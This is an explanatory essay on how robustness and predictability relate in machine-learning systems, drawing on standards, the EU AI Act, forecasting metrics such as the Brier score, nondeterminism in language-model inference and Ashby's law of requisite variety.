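# Robustness and predictability in machine-learning systems: why steady results can come by less predictable paths

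## What robustness means, and what it leaves open

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to avoid unintended results when outside conditions or the quality of its data change. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what the system will do. A robust system can still be hard to predict, because it may keep its result steady by varying what it does along the way.

A self-driving delivery car, for example, reaches the customer by six o'clock whether the streets are empty or jammed, because it changes route whenever the road ahead fills up. The dispatcher can promise a delivery by six, but she cannot name the streets the car will use. Arrival by six is the *result*, the outcome on which people judge the car. The streets and turns are its *path*, the visible steps by which it gets there. The car's *internal processing* is the computation that turns camera images into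 steering commands, which an onlooker cannot see. Two cars could drive the same streets using quite different computations, so path and processing need separate names.

### Models, policies, shift and entropy

Much of the computation in such a car comes from a trained model. In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning the programmer writes a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then sets the parameters so that the function's outputs come close to the right ones on a large collection of examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, stresses how far this departs from older practice, since data rather than written instructions determine how a learned component behaves. An engineer can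 therefore learn rather little from the program code about what the model will do with an input unlike its examples.

When a task requires a series of actions rather than a single answer, training produces a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. For example, a driving policy might turn right when there is a jam ahead and a free side street on the right. A learned policy is usually a function that maps observations to actions, like any other model, rather than a list of separate rules. Engineers often obtain one by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a numerical reward for what follows, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters towards actions that bring more reward over the long run.

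A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A self-driving car trained in a dry city faces one when it is used in a rainy city. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023), a short survey for computer scientists and policymakers, describes how the performance of a system that is remarkably competent in typical situations can drop steeply after a seemingly incidental change. In a subtler kind of shift, the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. For example, an empty street used to indicate a fast route, but it indicates a dead end now that the council has closed it off on one side. The Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Robustness* calls such cases concept drift, in which a model's output may still be accurate given its inputs but no longer relevant.

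*Entropy* puts a number on how uncertain a choice or an event is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Eight equally likely options have three bits of entropy, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one occurred. A single certain option has zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the delivery car uses eight routes equally often and arrives on time on 99 days out of 100. The route has three bits of entropy and the arrival about 0.08. Someone who predicts an on-time arrival every day will nearly always be right, but will guess the route wrong seven times in eight. Someone with the live traffic feed might predict the route much better.

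### Two kinds of variation

The definition has two parts, outside conditions and data quality, and engineers paired them long before the current interest in AI. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, includes a 2010 definition from the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, which describes robustness as the degree to which something functions correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment.

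Fog is an obvious example of a changed outside condition. A changed interface is a less obvious one. For example, the car's software might look up free bays through a parking service. If the service's operator renames a field in the replies overnight, the software can't use them the next morning, even though the streets haven't changed.

Data can be missing, noisy or mislabelled. Hospital records are prone to these faults because staff enter them under pressure and for purposes other than machine learning. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*, a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, recommend checking such records for completeness, conformance and plausibility, since errors spread from one stage of the software to the next. They also point out that a gap in clinical data may itself carry information about the patient. For example, a doctor who orders no blood test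 may have judged the patient well enough not to need one. Tolerating missing data therefore takes more than filling every gap with the average value, which discards this information.

The effect of bad data also depends on when they arrive. If a few hundred photographs of cyclists are labelled "pedestrian" in the training data, they have a lasting effect on the model's parameters. A dirty camera lens causes errors only while the system is in use, and they end when someone wipes it. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, a survey of how companies keep learned systems running, add that people usually fail to anticipate the corruptions that occur in real applications. Any tester's list of disturbances is therefore partly a guess.

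Writers disagree about whether robustness includes withstanding deliberate attacks. Jensen and colleagues exclude adversarial changes, which are designed to make the system fail, and treat them as a security matter. Bayram and Ahmed count adversarial data among the things a robust system must withstand. Both usages are defensible, but a car that is robust in the narrower sense may fail when it meets a doctored road sign. A buyer therefore learns little from the claim that a system "is robust" until the maker specifies the range of variation it covers.

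### Two formal versions

The more exact of the common definitions concerns small changes to a single input. Let f be a classifier, a model that assigns to each input x one label from a fixed list, and let ‖x − x′‖ be the distance between two inputs. For pictures this might be the largest change in the brightness of any pixel. Then f is *locally robust* at x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

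Delseny and colleagues give essentially this definition, writing δ for the radius. The words "for every" make it demanding, because a tester can try a million slightly altered copies of a stop sign and still miss the one that flips the label. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on the robustness of neural networks accordingly distinguishes demonstrating that a system maintains its performance, which statistical analysis can do, from proving it. Proof is sometimes possible. Delseny and colleagues describe Reluplex, a method that extends a classical optimisation algorithm and works on networks of moderate size (eight layers of 300 nodes each, in their example). Engineers applied it to a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and proved properties such as the absence of unnecessary turning advice. Researchers have also used Reluplex to establish local robustness. The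 method can only handle properties that can be expressed in linear combinations of variables, which excludes much of what people want from a system.

The definition applies at a particular input x. When inputs can vary continuously, a classifier can be locally robust at every input, with a single fixed radius ε, only if it gives them all the same label. For example, a picture of a cat can be turned into a picture of a lorry through a chain of intermediate pictures, each within ε of the next. If the classifier were locally robust at every picture in the chain, the label could not change at any step, so the cat and the lorry would share one. Researchers therefore test local robustness at chosen inputs and report the share of them at which it holds.

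Another formal version suits policies better. Fix a set C of conditions, and write J(π, c) for the performance of a policy π under condition c, for instance the share of deliveries that arrive on time. The *worst-case performance* of the policy over C is

W(π) = min J(π, c), taken over all c in C

If the car is on time for 98% of deliveries in clear weather, 95% in rain, 90% in fog and 84% when a bridge closes, its worst-case performance is 84%. The plain average would be nearly 92%, and a fairer average would require knowing how often bridges close. The minimum can be calculated without that information, but it depends heavily on which conditions C includes. Without the bridge closure, the same car scores 90%. If C also includes a blizzard in which no vehicle can move, every policy scores zero, so the measure no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

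Jensen and colleagues observe that a change in conditions can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do worse. They conclude that robustness is relative and comes in degrees, with a system being more or less robust than some alternative. On that view, the car's performance in fog is better judged against other cars in the same fog than against its own performance in sunshine.

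Local robustness and worst-case performance also differ in what they compare. Local robustness compares the model's answer on an altered input with its answer on the original, regardless of whether either is correct. A network that mistakes a particular stop sign for a speed limit sign, and keeps doing so under every small change to the picture, is locally robust at that picture. Worst-case performance counts correct answers, so it registers the mistake.

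### Accuracy, reliability, resilience

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a given set of inputs. It describes one set of conditions, while robustness concerns how accuracy, or any other measure of success, changes when conditions change. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other, and Bayram and Ahmed cite several studies that report this trade-off.

In engineering, *reliability* usually means doing the intended job consistently under the conditions the makers had in mind. A van that starts every morning in a mild climate is reliable, and its owner finds out how robust it is in the first hard winter. Standards do not always separate the two terms. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to the 2023 standard on neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial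 intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), numbered 22989, has separate clauses for robustness, reliability, resilience and predictability. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has the same text.

*Resilience* concerns what happens once something has gone wrong, and sources again define it differently. Delseny and colleagues define it as the ability to continue operating after a fault. Bayram and Ahmed use it mainly for the capacity to recover from failures. *Measuring complexity* (2019), a survey of complex systems, likewise treats it as recovery from a disturbance, in contrast to stability, which means maintaining structure or function while the disturbance lasts. A draft standard by ISO/IEC (2024) defines it more broadly as the ability to provide a required capability in the face of adversity, and notes that people may require something different of a system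 under adversity. Suppose the delivery car loses a camera, pulls over, restarts its software and arrives at seven. It is resilient in one common sense because it recovered, but if it was supposed to arrive by six, it was not robust to the loss of a camera.

### The wording of the standards and of the AI Act

The formal standards define robustness in similar terms, but the small differences in wording matter. An ISO/IEC technical report on trustworthy AI, which Bayram and Ahmed quote, defines it as "the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any condition". In the specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, which Jensen and colleagues quote, the system maintains that level "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC 25059, as the software-architecture site arc42 reproduces it, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", partly because software engineers tend to take "performance"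 to mean speed.

No machine maintains its level of performance under literally "any condition". A delivery car, for example, does not do so in a flood. "A variety of circumstances" is attainable, but a maker could satisfy it with a car that performs well in only two kinds of light rain. With either phrase, someone still has to write down the set C.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses that carry heavier duties. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article does not define robustness. Its fourth paragraph comes closest to a definition, requiring such systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies"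 in the system or its surroundings, especially where people or other systems interact with it. A later paragraph treats data poisoning and adversarial examples as matters of cybersecurity. The Act thus separates accidents from attacks roughly as Jensen and colleagues do.

A reader thinking about predictability could misread the word "consistently", which refers here to the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A car whose on-time rate stays at 95% for ten years performs consistently in that respect even if it never drives the same route twice. The article also lists technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. A backup plan gives the system another way to reach the result, which adds to the number of things it might do.

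### Hard cases

A spam filter that labels every message "not spam" is perfectly stable under a draft ISO/IEC standard, which defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". It is also locally robust at every input and for every radius, even though it filters out no spam. It does not meet the plain-language definition of robustness, because that definition includes the word "unintended". Letting spam into the inbox is an unintended result, so the filter fails on the first spam message, whether conditions are good or bad.

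Worst-case performance deals with this problem only if someone has chosen the measure J carefully. If J is the share of spam that the filter catches, the useless filter scores zero. If J is overall accuracy, and 95 of every 100 messages are legitimate under all the conditions in C, its worst case is 95%, which might well beat that of a filter that does catch spam.

Scoring robustness by the share of performance that survives a disturbance can also mislead. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on clean data and 81% under noise, so it keeps 81/90, or 0.9, of its accuracy. Another is right 60% of the time on both, so it keeps 60/60, or 1.0. The second model has the better ratio, even though it is less accurate both on clean data and under noise. Ranking by worst-case performance puts the first model ahead, 81% to 60%.

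The ratio is still useful because it measures how much the disturbance reduces accuracy. The reduction is considerable for the better model, whose errors rise from 10 in 100 to 19. The 60% model's success rate is also easier to forecast without knowing how noisy next week's data will be. That is a kind of predictability, but it is probably not worth giving up 21 correct answers in every hundred. It makes sense to report the ratio beside both raw figures.

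The definition leaves open whether a system that refuses to act counts as robust. A delivery car that stays in the garage whenever there is fog will never crash in fog, but it won't deliver any parcels then either. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion tool for teams developing AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, lists switching to a predefined safe mode and handing the problem to a human operator among the responses a robust system should have ready. Whether the car counts as robust depends on whether its owner regards an undelivered parcel as an unintended result or as an acceptable consequence of avoiding a crash, and no formula can make that judgement for the owner.

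### The freedom in the definition

Jensen and colleagues classify robust systems by how they achieve robustness, using vehicles as an example. An *invariant* vehicle drives the same way whatever the lighting, temperature or road condition. A *responsive* vehicle slows down when snow or dust obscures the road, and does so again whenever it meets the same conditions. An *adaptive* vehicle learns from experience how dust affects braking, so it may drive differently on its tenth dusty day than on its first. All three can meet the same definition of robustness, with the same on-time rate and accident record. But an observer needs to know the adaptive vehicle's history as well as the current conditions to predict what it will do.

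Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues expect engineers to prefer invariance, because an invariant system loses no time adjusting. They expect successful responsive and adaptive systems to hold up over a wider range of changes. If they are right, widening the range of conditions tends to favour designs whose actions vary, although the definition of robustness does not require variation. For example, a car that reaches every customer by six along one fixed, always empty road would be both robust and completely predictable.

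*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) similarly argues that flexibility on a lower level can make a system robust on a higher one. A car's freedom to change streets, for example, is on the lower level, and its punctual arrival is on the higher. The same distinction applies when an engineer applies local robustness to a policy, requiring the same action for all nearly identical observations. This restricts the car's behaviour because it treats a single turn as the result, but the computation behind the turn remains free.

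In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) argues that when an organism robustly corrects its components' errors, there is less pressure on those components to perform well, and they may become less reliable or drift in their design. He links this dynamic to the densely connected wiring of artificial neural networks, but its application to trained models is a hypothesis that needs evidence from those models.

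Several publications warn about the drawbacks of this freedom. *Why AI systems are so hard to predict*, a trade-press article in Semiconductor Engineering, describes re-routing in AI systems as less predictable than in older electronics, which re-route signals around a fault. According to *Measuring Robustness*, adaptation to unforeseen inputs "should not come at the cost of predictability". Bayram and Ahmed mention that interpretability, or how easily people can understand a system's workings, may decrease as robust systems become more complex. These cautions from practice carry less weight than an argument or an experiment would, but they all concern the same gap in the definition of robustness.

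Local robustness fixes the answer, f(x), and W(π) depends only on the score, J. Neither formula includes the computation that produces the answer or the turns the car takes between the depot and the door. A designer who cares about those turns can write them into J, for example by counting only deliveries along an approved road. The road then becomes part of the result, but anything the designer left out is no more constrained than before.

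## What predictability means, and for whom

Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information and resources, can say in advance what a system will do. The predictability of the dispatcher's delivery car depends on whether she wants to forecast its arrival time, its route or how its software will process the next camera image. It also depends on the observer, since a stranger at the kerb, the dispatcher with her live traffic feed and an engineer with a full copy of the software will differ greatly in how well they can forecast the same car.

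### What there is to predict

We can separately forecast a system's result, its path to that result and its internal processing. We can also ask a coarser question about the result, whether it will be acceptable. Nobody can guess the exact wording of a wedding invitation that a language model is about to write, but a friend of the couple may forecast fairly well whether they will like it. In the 2026 journal article *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues build their account on this coarser question and call the measure of acceptability *validity*. In their view, predicting every action of a self-driving car is neither possible nor necessary, but passengers do need to know whether it will get them to their destination safely.

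Zhou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that study cannot remove, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited information or modelling ability, so more of either reduces it. They rate epistemic uncertainty as very hard to overcome for the car's surroundings, hard for the car's own actions, and potentially manageable for validity. Some randomness remains in all three, since another driver may swerve without warning. These ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but the reason behind them is sound. Many different journeys end in a safe arrival, so a forecaster can predict the arrival correctly without knowing which journey the car will make.

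Predictability also depends on the forecast's scale and lead time. The dispatcher may be unsure whether Tuesday's trip will succeed but quite sure what share of trips will succeed this month. She will also forecast a trip better when the car is one street from its destination than when it is still in the depot.

### The lowest error within a budget

Zhou and colleagues define the *unpredictability* Q as the lowest expected error that any predictor within a fixed budget can reach:

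Q(p, E, F_b) = min 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], taken over all p̂ in F_b

The symbols have the following meanings:

- i is an instance of the task, such as one trip, s is the system and u is the user.
- E is the distribution of these combinations, that is, how often each trip, car and passenger occurs.
- V is validity and v is the value it takes, for instance 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else.
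- p is the true probability of each value of V, given i, s and u.
- p̂ is a predictor, which supplies an estimate of that probability.
- F_b is the family of predictors available within the budget b, which may limit data, computing power or the number of facts a predictor can use.
- S is the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is in.
- 𝔼 is the average penalty over trips and outcomes.

The penalty has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. One such rule is the *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome over many forecasts, so a perfect score is zero.

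Zhou and colleagues illustrate the floor under the error with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let q be the forecast probability of heads. The expected Brier score is

0.7(q − 1)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The best forecast is q = 0.7, which makes the squared term zero and leaves 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster who is certain of heads is right seven times in ten but scores 0.30 on average, because each miss adds a full point. The squared term is the epistemic part of the error, which study can remove, and 0.21 is the aleatoric part. For any event with probability r, the lowest possible average score is r(1 − r). It is highest, at 0.25, for a fair coin, and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

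Predictability depends as much on what information a forecaster has and how complex a formula they can use as on the system itself. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of trips, but under different combinations of fog and winding road. A simple formula can forecast car A well using only how winding the road is, and car B using only fog. Cars C and D require both facts. For cars E and F, simple formulas fail even with both.

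Suppose a car always succeeds in clear weather and always fails in fog, and fog occurs on three days in eight. An observer who never checks the weather can do no better than forecast a 0.625 chance of success every day, for a Brier score of about 0.23, while one who checks it scores zero. An earlier version of the article, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), makes the same point about phenomena that look unpredictable until someone finds a pattern through a new method or more thought.

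We know the coin's floor only because the example gives the odds. Nobody can try every predictor on a real system, so a measured score is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on Q. An engineer who calls a machine unpredictable has usually shown only that the predictors she tried did badly. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that researchers can never know whether they have removed all the reducible error, especially in open systems that keep changing.

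### Who makes the forecast

People can predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task, the system can estimate its own chances, or engineers can train a separate model to predict the outcome from the system's past successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues report how well several methods predicted whether a given agent would complete a given navigation task in the Animal AI Olympics, a competition between AI agents.

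| Basis of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome, stated as certain | 0.453 |
| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| The success rate of the particular agent | 0.176 |
| The agent's identity and all features of the task | 0.148 |
| The agent's identity and three features of the task | 0.154 |

The top two scores fit the coin arithmetic. If forecasting the more common outcome with certainty scores 0.453, that outcome occurred 54.7% of the time, and always giving it a 54.7% chance scores 0.547 × 0.453, or 0.248. Knowing which agent was competing brought the largest improvement after that. Three facts about the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis) then did nearly as well as the full list. The agents were the same throughout, and only the forecaster's information and method changed.

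A model's confidence in its own answers can also be a good predictor of whether they are right. On a data-reformatting task, the confidence of four versions of the language model GPT-3 had Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, compared with 0.125 to 0.144 for a small separate model (lower is better). But the user gets GPT-3's confidence only after running it and paying for the answer, while the separate model gives its estimate beforehand.

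Ordinary users are worse at predicting an AI's performance. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people forecast whether an AI would succeed. Their average error score was about 0.25, roughly what someone would score by answering "fifty-fifty" every time, whereas a well-calibrated predictor would have scored 0.15. The participants judged the AI as they would a person, so they lost trust after one slip on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard one. An AI system can therefore be fairly predictable to a statistician with its test records but hardly predictable to the people who use it.

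### Determinism

A system is *deterministic* if the same input and internal state always give the same output. Determinism depends only on the system, whereas predictability also depends on the observer. Zhou and colleagues note that unpredictability can approach zero, given enough data and time, if nothing in a situation is random and the family of predictors includes every computable function. They add that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

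*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a starker example from learning theory, a deterministic sequence of symbols on which an informed predictor makes no errors while an uninformed one has at least an even chance of error at every step. Even the best possible predictor of fair coin flips averages half an error per step, so the uninformed observer could not tell from her error count alone whether the sequence followed a fixed rule she did not know or was random.

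Random events can still add up to a predictable total. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will lie between 49% and 51% about 95 times in 100. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study of data problems in military systems, describes failures that are inevitable over a long enough period of use but cannot be anticipated individually. A commander who knows the failure rate can plan for the overall number of failures, but this is little help to the people at the place where one happens.

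### The same prompt, different answers

Language models show how hard it can be to say whether a system is deterministic. They write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how freely the software chooses among the high-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by the vendor Morph, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. Morph sells a code-editing tool and has an interest in the problem, and the number presumably varies with the prompt and the server.

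Part of the cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post, gives an example. In ordinary arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) both equal 0.1. On a computer, the first comes to 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, while the second still comes to 0.1.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab attribute the varying order of additions to the load on the server, in a 2025 article that Willison (2025) quotes on his link blog. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size rises and falls with traffic. The software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding differs too. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable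 sequence. He and Thinking Machines Lab reject this explanation because calculating a language model's scores usually doesn't involve the kind of addition that depends on which calculation finishes first.

The resulting changes are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "quick" and "fast" have nearly equal scores as the next word, a rounding difference can put "fast" ahead, and the model then continues a different sentence.

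The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic output slowed SGLang, a program for running language models, by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines article. SGLang also accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random choices, so users can get repeatable text even at temperatures above zero.

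Whether the original variation counts as random depends on what the observer can see. A user who sends a prompt can't see the other requests in her batch, so the variation looks random to her. An engineer with a complete record of the batches could, in principle, repeat the calculation. Restoring determinism lets the user test a prompt today and rely on the same answer tomorrow, but it doesn't help her predict the answer to a prompt that nobody has run.

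### Explanation after the event

*Explainability* concerns reasons, which people usually want after something has happened. When a delivery robot loses a parcel, its makers may be able to reconstruct the cause from its records. Zhou and colleagues care more about whether anyone could have anticipated the loss. Being able to explain an event doesn't guarantee being able to predict it, or vice versa. For example, investigators can explain a crash that no one foresaw, and a cook who has never heard of a thermostat can predict when the oven light will go out.

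It can also be hard to predict when a simple, easily explained system will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that must route customer complaints to one of five departments. A crude version sends every complaint to department four, which is correct for 15% of them. Anyone can explain this version in a sentence and predict its output without error. But to predict which complaints it will route correctly, an observer has to work out which ones belong to department four, which is much of the job the program was supposed to do.

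When two programs are both usually wrong, the better one can be harder to forecast. An observer who cannot read the complaints and forecasts a 15% chance of success each time has an expected Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. If the program instead sent every complaint to the largest department, which receives 35% of them, it would be right more than twice as often, but the same observer, now forecasting 35%, would have a worse score of about 0.23.

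### Definitions from security research

Some of the more careful definitions of predictability come from work for military planners, who want to know what a weapon will do. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers both right and wrong outcomes. An outcome is predictable if someone could have foreseen it when the system went into use, whether or not it follows logically from the system's workings. Taddeo and colleagues warn that even a system with no design errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseen.

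*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) is a study of the same problem in military AI, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that an AI system should do what people expect and do it for reasons people can understand. A system may meet either requirement without the other, and neither requires the system to succeed. For example, a drone that loses its way whenever its satellite signal drops is still predictable if its operators know this will happen.

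Other writers include success in their definition of predictability. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* holds that, laws of physics aside, predictability is always a matter of degree, and that a weapon is predictable when it behaves as anticipated and achieves the intended result. By that definition, the drone is unpredictable even though everyone knows what it will do. The definition suits weapons buyers, who want both the anticipated behaviour and the intended result. It is less suitable for comparing robustness with predictability, because it makes every predictable system partly robust by definition. The definitions of Taddeo and colleagues and Holland Michel keep robustness and predictability separate, which makes it possible to study how they affect each other.

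### What robustness makes predictable

Zhou and colleagues give a system that always succeeds an unpredictability of zero, because a forecaster who says "success" every time is never wrong. A system that always fails also scores zero, so they want engineers to weigh predictability together with the success rate. They also observe that people can make good use of a system that is not robust if they can forecast the conditions under which it works.

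A similar guarantee holds for systems that fall short of perfection. Let w be a policy's worst-case success rate over a set of conditions C, and suppose that w is at least one half. Whatever the mix of conditions, the overall success rate r is then at least w. An observer who forecasts w every time has an expected Brier score of

w² + r(1 − 2w) ≤ w(1 − w)

The inequality holds because the left-hand side does not increase as r rises, and it equals w(1 − w) when r = w. For the car that is on time for at least 84% of deliveries in every listed condition, the limit is about 0.13. If the guarantee were 99%, the limit would be about 0.01. The observer needs only the guarantee and some assurance that conditions will stay within C, not a weather report or knowledge of the software.

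The restriction to systems that succeed at least half the time is necessary, as the complaint router showed. Even above one half, the result only limits how unpredictable a system can be, so one system may be both more accurate and harder to forecast than another if its failures follow no visible pattern. In the Animal AI competition, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than another called Juohmaru but much less predictable. The limit tightens towards zero only as w approaches one, so robustness must be strong to make a system's results predictable to nearly everyone.

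The guarantee does not extend to the path. Zhou and colleagues define Q for validity, but the same construction works if V stands for the car's next turn or for some quantity inside its software. A worst-case success rate of 99% does not limit Q in either case. Robustness can therefore conflict with the predictability of the path or the internal processing, but hardly with that of the result, as long as the success measure captures what people intended.

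An observer who cannot forecast the path exactly may still be able to exclude parts of it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent "weakly predictable" in a given context if there is a decision d* that an observer can rule out. For an agent that only approximately maximises its expected benefit, some alternative d must beat d* by more than a margin λ under every candidate model of how the agent sees the world:

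min Δ > λ, taken over all candidate models

Here Δ is the expected benefit of d minus that of d*. The margin allows for an agent that does not reliably distinguish between options of nearly equal value. The dispatcher's car may have eight good routes and choose among them for reasons she cannot follow. But if a flooded underpass would delay the car by an hour under any plausible account of the information it has, she can be confident that it will take another route.

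## The argument that steady results need varied actions

The case for a tension between robustness and predictability concerns a system's path, since a robust result is itself fairly easy to forecast. The argument has five steps:

1. Conditions vary.
2. If a system acted the same way each time, its result would vary with the conditions.
3. So a steady result needs actions that vary with the conditions.
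4. An observer does not know the conditions in advance, or cannot work out how the system will respond to them.
5. So the system's path is less predictable than that of a system that ignores the conditions.

Two ways of heating a room illustrate the argument. A timer runs a heater from six to eight every morning. Anyone who has read the dial can predict when the heater will be on next Tuesday, but the room will be stuffy on a mild morning and chilly in a frost. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls below 20°C and off when it is warm enough, which keeps the room close to 20°C in any ordinary weather. But predicting when the heater will run next Tuesday then requires knowing how cold the day will be and whether anyone will leave a window open.

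### The law of requisite variety

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the actions must vary, but they don't establish how much. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby works out the minimum variation needed. He imagines a game in which player D, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row in a table of outcomes. Player R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. R tries to get the same outcome every time.

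Ashby first considers tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is fixed. This is a strong form of premise 2. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so R can bring it about for at most c of the r disturbances. However well R plays, at least r/c different outcomes must therefore occur across the r disturbances. Ashby named this result the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

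Suppose a ferry crosses a river whose current carries it one to eight berths downstream, with all eight distances equally likely. The helmsman can correct for the drift by aiming upstream by some number of berths. If he always aims straight across, the ferry may land at any of eight berths. If he has two corrections, zero and four, he can use zero for drifts of one to four berths and four for drifts of five to eight, so the ferry always lands at one of the first four berths. No other pair of corrections can reduce the number of possible landing berths below four, because with two corrections at most two of the eight drifts can end at the same berth. To land at the same berth every day, he needs eight corrections.

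| Corrections available | Fewest landing berths | Entropy of the correction | Entropy of the landing berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The two entropies add up to three bits in every row. When the helmsman never corrects, someone who knows nothing about the current can predict his steering but not where he lands. When he corrects fully, that person can predict only the landing.

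Ashby also proves the law for disturbances that are not equally likely. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. A vertical bar means "given", so H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The condition on the columns becomes

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

There are two ways to split the joint uncertainty about D and R, and they must agree:

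H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty about R and E. That in turn is at most H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

For the ferry with two corrections, H(D) is three bits and H(R) is one bit. H(R|D) is zero because the current determines which correction the helmsman uses. The landing berth must therefore have at least two bits of entropy, as in the table.

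The difference H(R) − H(R|D) measures how much the response reveals about the disturbance. Uncertainty about the outcome can fall by at most this amount, so varied actions help only if they match the conditions. A helmsman who picked one of the eight corrections at random, without looking at the river, would vary his steering as much as one who corrects perfectly, but he could land anywhere along a stretch of fifteen berths. Engineers use deliberate randomness for other purposes, but it does not help in Ashby's game.

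An online notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Ashby stresses that it does not depend on experiment, since it only concerns how entries can fit in a rectangular table. No new device can therefore break it. But it applies to a real machine only if the machine's circumstances meet the condition on the columns, and whether they do is an empirical question.

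### Blocking a disturbance

Many circumstances do not meet the condition. Ashby gives another table, with five disturbances and four responses, in which R wants outcome *a*. Each response produces *a* against only some of the disturbances:

| Response | Disturbances against which it produces *a* |
|---|---|
| α | 2 |
| β | 3 and 5 |
| γ | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| δ | 1 and 3 |

If disturbance 5 never occurs, R can play γ every time and win without looking at what D has done. A fixed action then gives a steady result under varying conditions, contrary to premise 2. If disturbance 5 does occur, R needs one more response, β. Two responses are then enough for five disturbances, whereas a table without repeats would require five. Whether a fixed action is enough therefore depends on the range of conditions that a designer has promised to cover, because a single extra condition can make a varied action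 necessary.

In nature and engineering, one response can give the same outcome under different disturbances, often because something absorbs them. Ashby contrasts a tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing, and the animal need not know which one is coming. The fencer has to vary his actions to survive, watching his opponent and meeting each attack with its own parry. Insulation protects a room as the shell protects the tortoise. A wine cellar several metres underground stays at nearly the same temperature all year without a heater.

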